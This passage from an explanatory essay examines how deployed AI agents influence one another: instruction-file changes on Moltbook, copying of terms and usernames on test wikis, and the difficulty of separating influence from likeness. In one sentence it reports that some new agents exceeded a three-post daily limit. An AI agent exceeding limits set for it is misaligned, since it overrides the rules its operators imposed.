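| 14 February | Ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | Such posts fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
| About 1 March | Complete redesign of the checklist | Posts per day fell by 48% |

Advice had less effect than steps and limits. Agents largely ignored a suggestion to upvote good posts until it became an explicit item on the checklist. The files may also explain why 63% of all posts went to "general", the only community named in their code examples.

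No comparison group of agents kept the old files, so other events could have contributed. The number of new agents nearly tripled around the change of 8 February, and the newcomers may have differed from earlier agents. They also averaged 3.6 posts on their first day despite a limit of three, so some exceeded it. The number of cryptocurrency posts fell by 83% after the ban of 14 February, but their share of posts in the main community fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, because other posts also declined.

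Still, a file that tens of thousands of agents download can move them all at once, without any of them reading another's posts.

### Agents that did copy

A different set of deployed agents copied a great deal. In May and June 2026, agents taking timed tests used small public wikis to leave notes for one another. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) analysed 1,201 usernames from these wikis in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*. The wikis kept every version of every page, so the researchers could reconstruct what an agent would have seen before it wrote.

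The agents chose pages roughly in proportion to how visible they were at that moment. A newcomer had about a one-in-five chance of choosing a page that took up a fifth of the last 100 lines in the list of recent edits. Among equally visible pages, newcomers were no more likely to choose one with fifty previous authors than one with only a few. Usernames followed the same pattern. If 20% of recent names contained "Scout", about 20% of newcomers used it too.

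For wording, De Marzo and colleagues studied 17 pairs of competing forms, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round of a test. They fitted the rule

P(A) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B) × (share of form A in view),

where μ_A and μ_B are the chances that an agent uses a form out of habit when it sees only the other one. This is the noisy voter model's copying rule, with habit as the noise. The two habits added up to 0.09 for terms coined on the wiki, 0.23 for near-synonyms and 0.28 for typography. In other words, about 91% of the choices between coined terms were copies.

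The agents did not all end up writing alike, because each mostly copied the page it was working on. When the page and the recent edits favoured different forms, the agent followed the page 72% of the time. Two uses of a convention were 19 percentage points more likely to match if they were on the same page. We calculate that this implies a correlation of at least 0.38 within a page, so any number of entries on one page would count as no more than 2.6 independent ones. Some of those entries came from the same agent, which inflates the correlation. The effective number of independent entries could be much higher across many pages.

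The wiki also differs from the voter model because old text stays visible, and agents keep copying it after its author has left. Whoever writes first on a page therefore has a lasting advantage, especially with a new term for which the model has no default.

These findings do not necessarily conflict with those from Moltbook. The wiki agents were choosing between conventions that mattered little to them, and they could see the examples as they chose. Li and colleagues looked for changes in subject matter over the next 20 posts an agent wrote after commenting on a post, which by then might no longer have been in its context. Agents may well copy what they are currently reading and then return to their own instructions.

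### Why records rarely separate influence from likeness

De Marzo and colleagues had to infer what each wiki agent read, because the logs record only what was available to it. Agents on the same page were also usually working on the same task, and if that task made certain words more natural, they would have used the same words without copying. Habit is a less likely explanation for a shared coined term than for shared capitalization, so the coined terms are the best evidence of copying in the record.

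On Moltbook it is even harder to tell whether linked accounts became alike through contact or were alike from the start. Price and colleagues found a tight cluster of 14 accounts that all promoted the cryptocurrency Nano in the same few communities. The idea could have spread from one account to another. But many of the accounts have nearly identical names, such as XNO_Scout and XNO_Advocate_Bot, so one owner may have created them to promote Nano, in which case they were alike before they were linked.

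Price and colleagues cite a 2011 paper in which Shalizi and Thomas argue that homophily (linking with similar others) and contagion are generically confounded in observational studies of social networks. Suppose, for example, that half the agents run on a model that uses a certain phrase 80% of the time, and half on one that uses it 20% of the time. Agents never copy each other, but 90% of their links are to agents with the same model. An agent will then use the phrase 64% of the time if its neighbour uses it, and 36% of the time if its neighbour does not. An observer who could not see the models might mistake this gap for influence.

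Comparing only agents with the same model would remove the gap, but just 1.5% of Moltbook agents name a model in their profiles. Researchers also can't see owners' private instructions. Knowing the order of events is of limited help, because agents with the same model may react to the same news at different speeds, and the slower ones will seem to follow the faster ones.

Researchers can learn more by intervening than by observing alone. Li and colleagues posted 45 questions on Moltbook asking agents to name influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received comments, and only one received valid recommendations. They took this as a sign that the agents had no shared memory of who mattered. But after the checklist change of 5 February, only 32% of all posts received a comment, so comments on a third of the questions may have been normal. A stronger experiment would show different posts to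 randomly chosen agents and record what they wrote next.

### Instances that serve separate users

Many deployed instances never read one another's output. A hiring tool may screen applicants for several employers, and a chatbot may advise thousands of investors separately. These instances can't copy one another directly, but similar inputs can still lead to similar outputs, which can be mistaken for the effect of a shared model.

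If two employers each reject half of the same applicants, and their decisions are unrelated, both will reject 25% of the applicants. But if half the applicants are weak, and each employer rejects 80% of the weak ones and 20% of the others, both will reject 34%, even if they use different tools. If they shared one tool that always gave the same verdict, both would reject 50%. Evidence of a shared tool's effect is therefore the excess over 34%, not over 25%, and measuring it requires employers with different tools to assess the same applicants.

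Similarly, if investors' trades become more one-sided after a chatbot launches, the investors may be following the same advice or reacting to the same news. Comparing trades before and after the launch cannot separate these explanations unless some investors had no access to the chatbot. Brief outages would make a better test because they remove the chatbot's advice while the news continues, provided they do not coincide with unusual days in the market.
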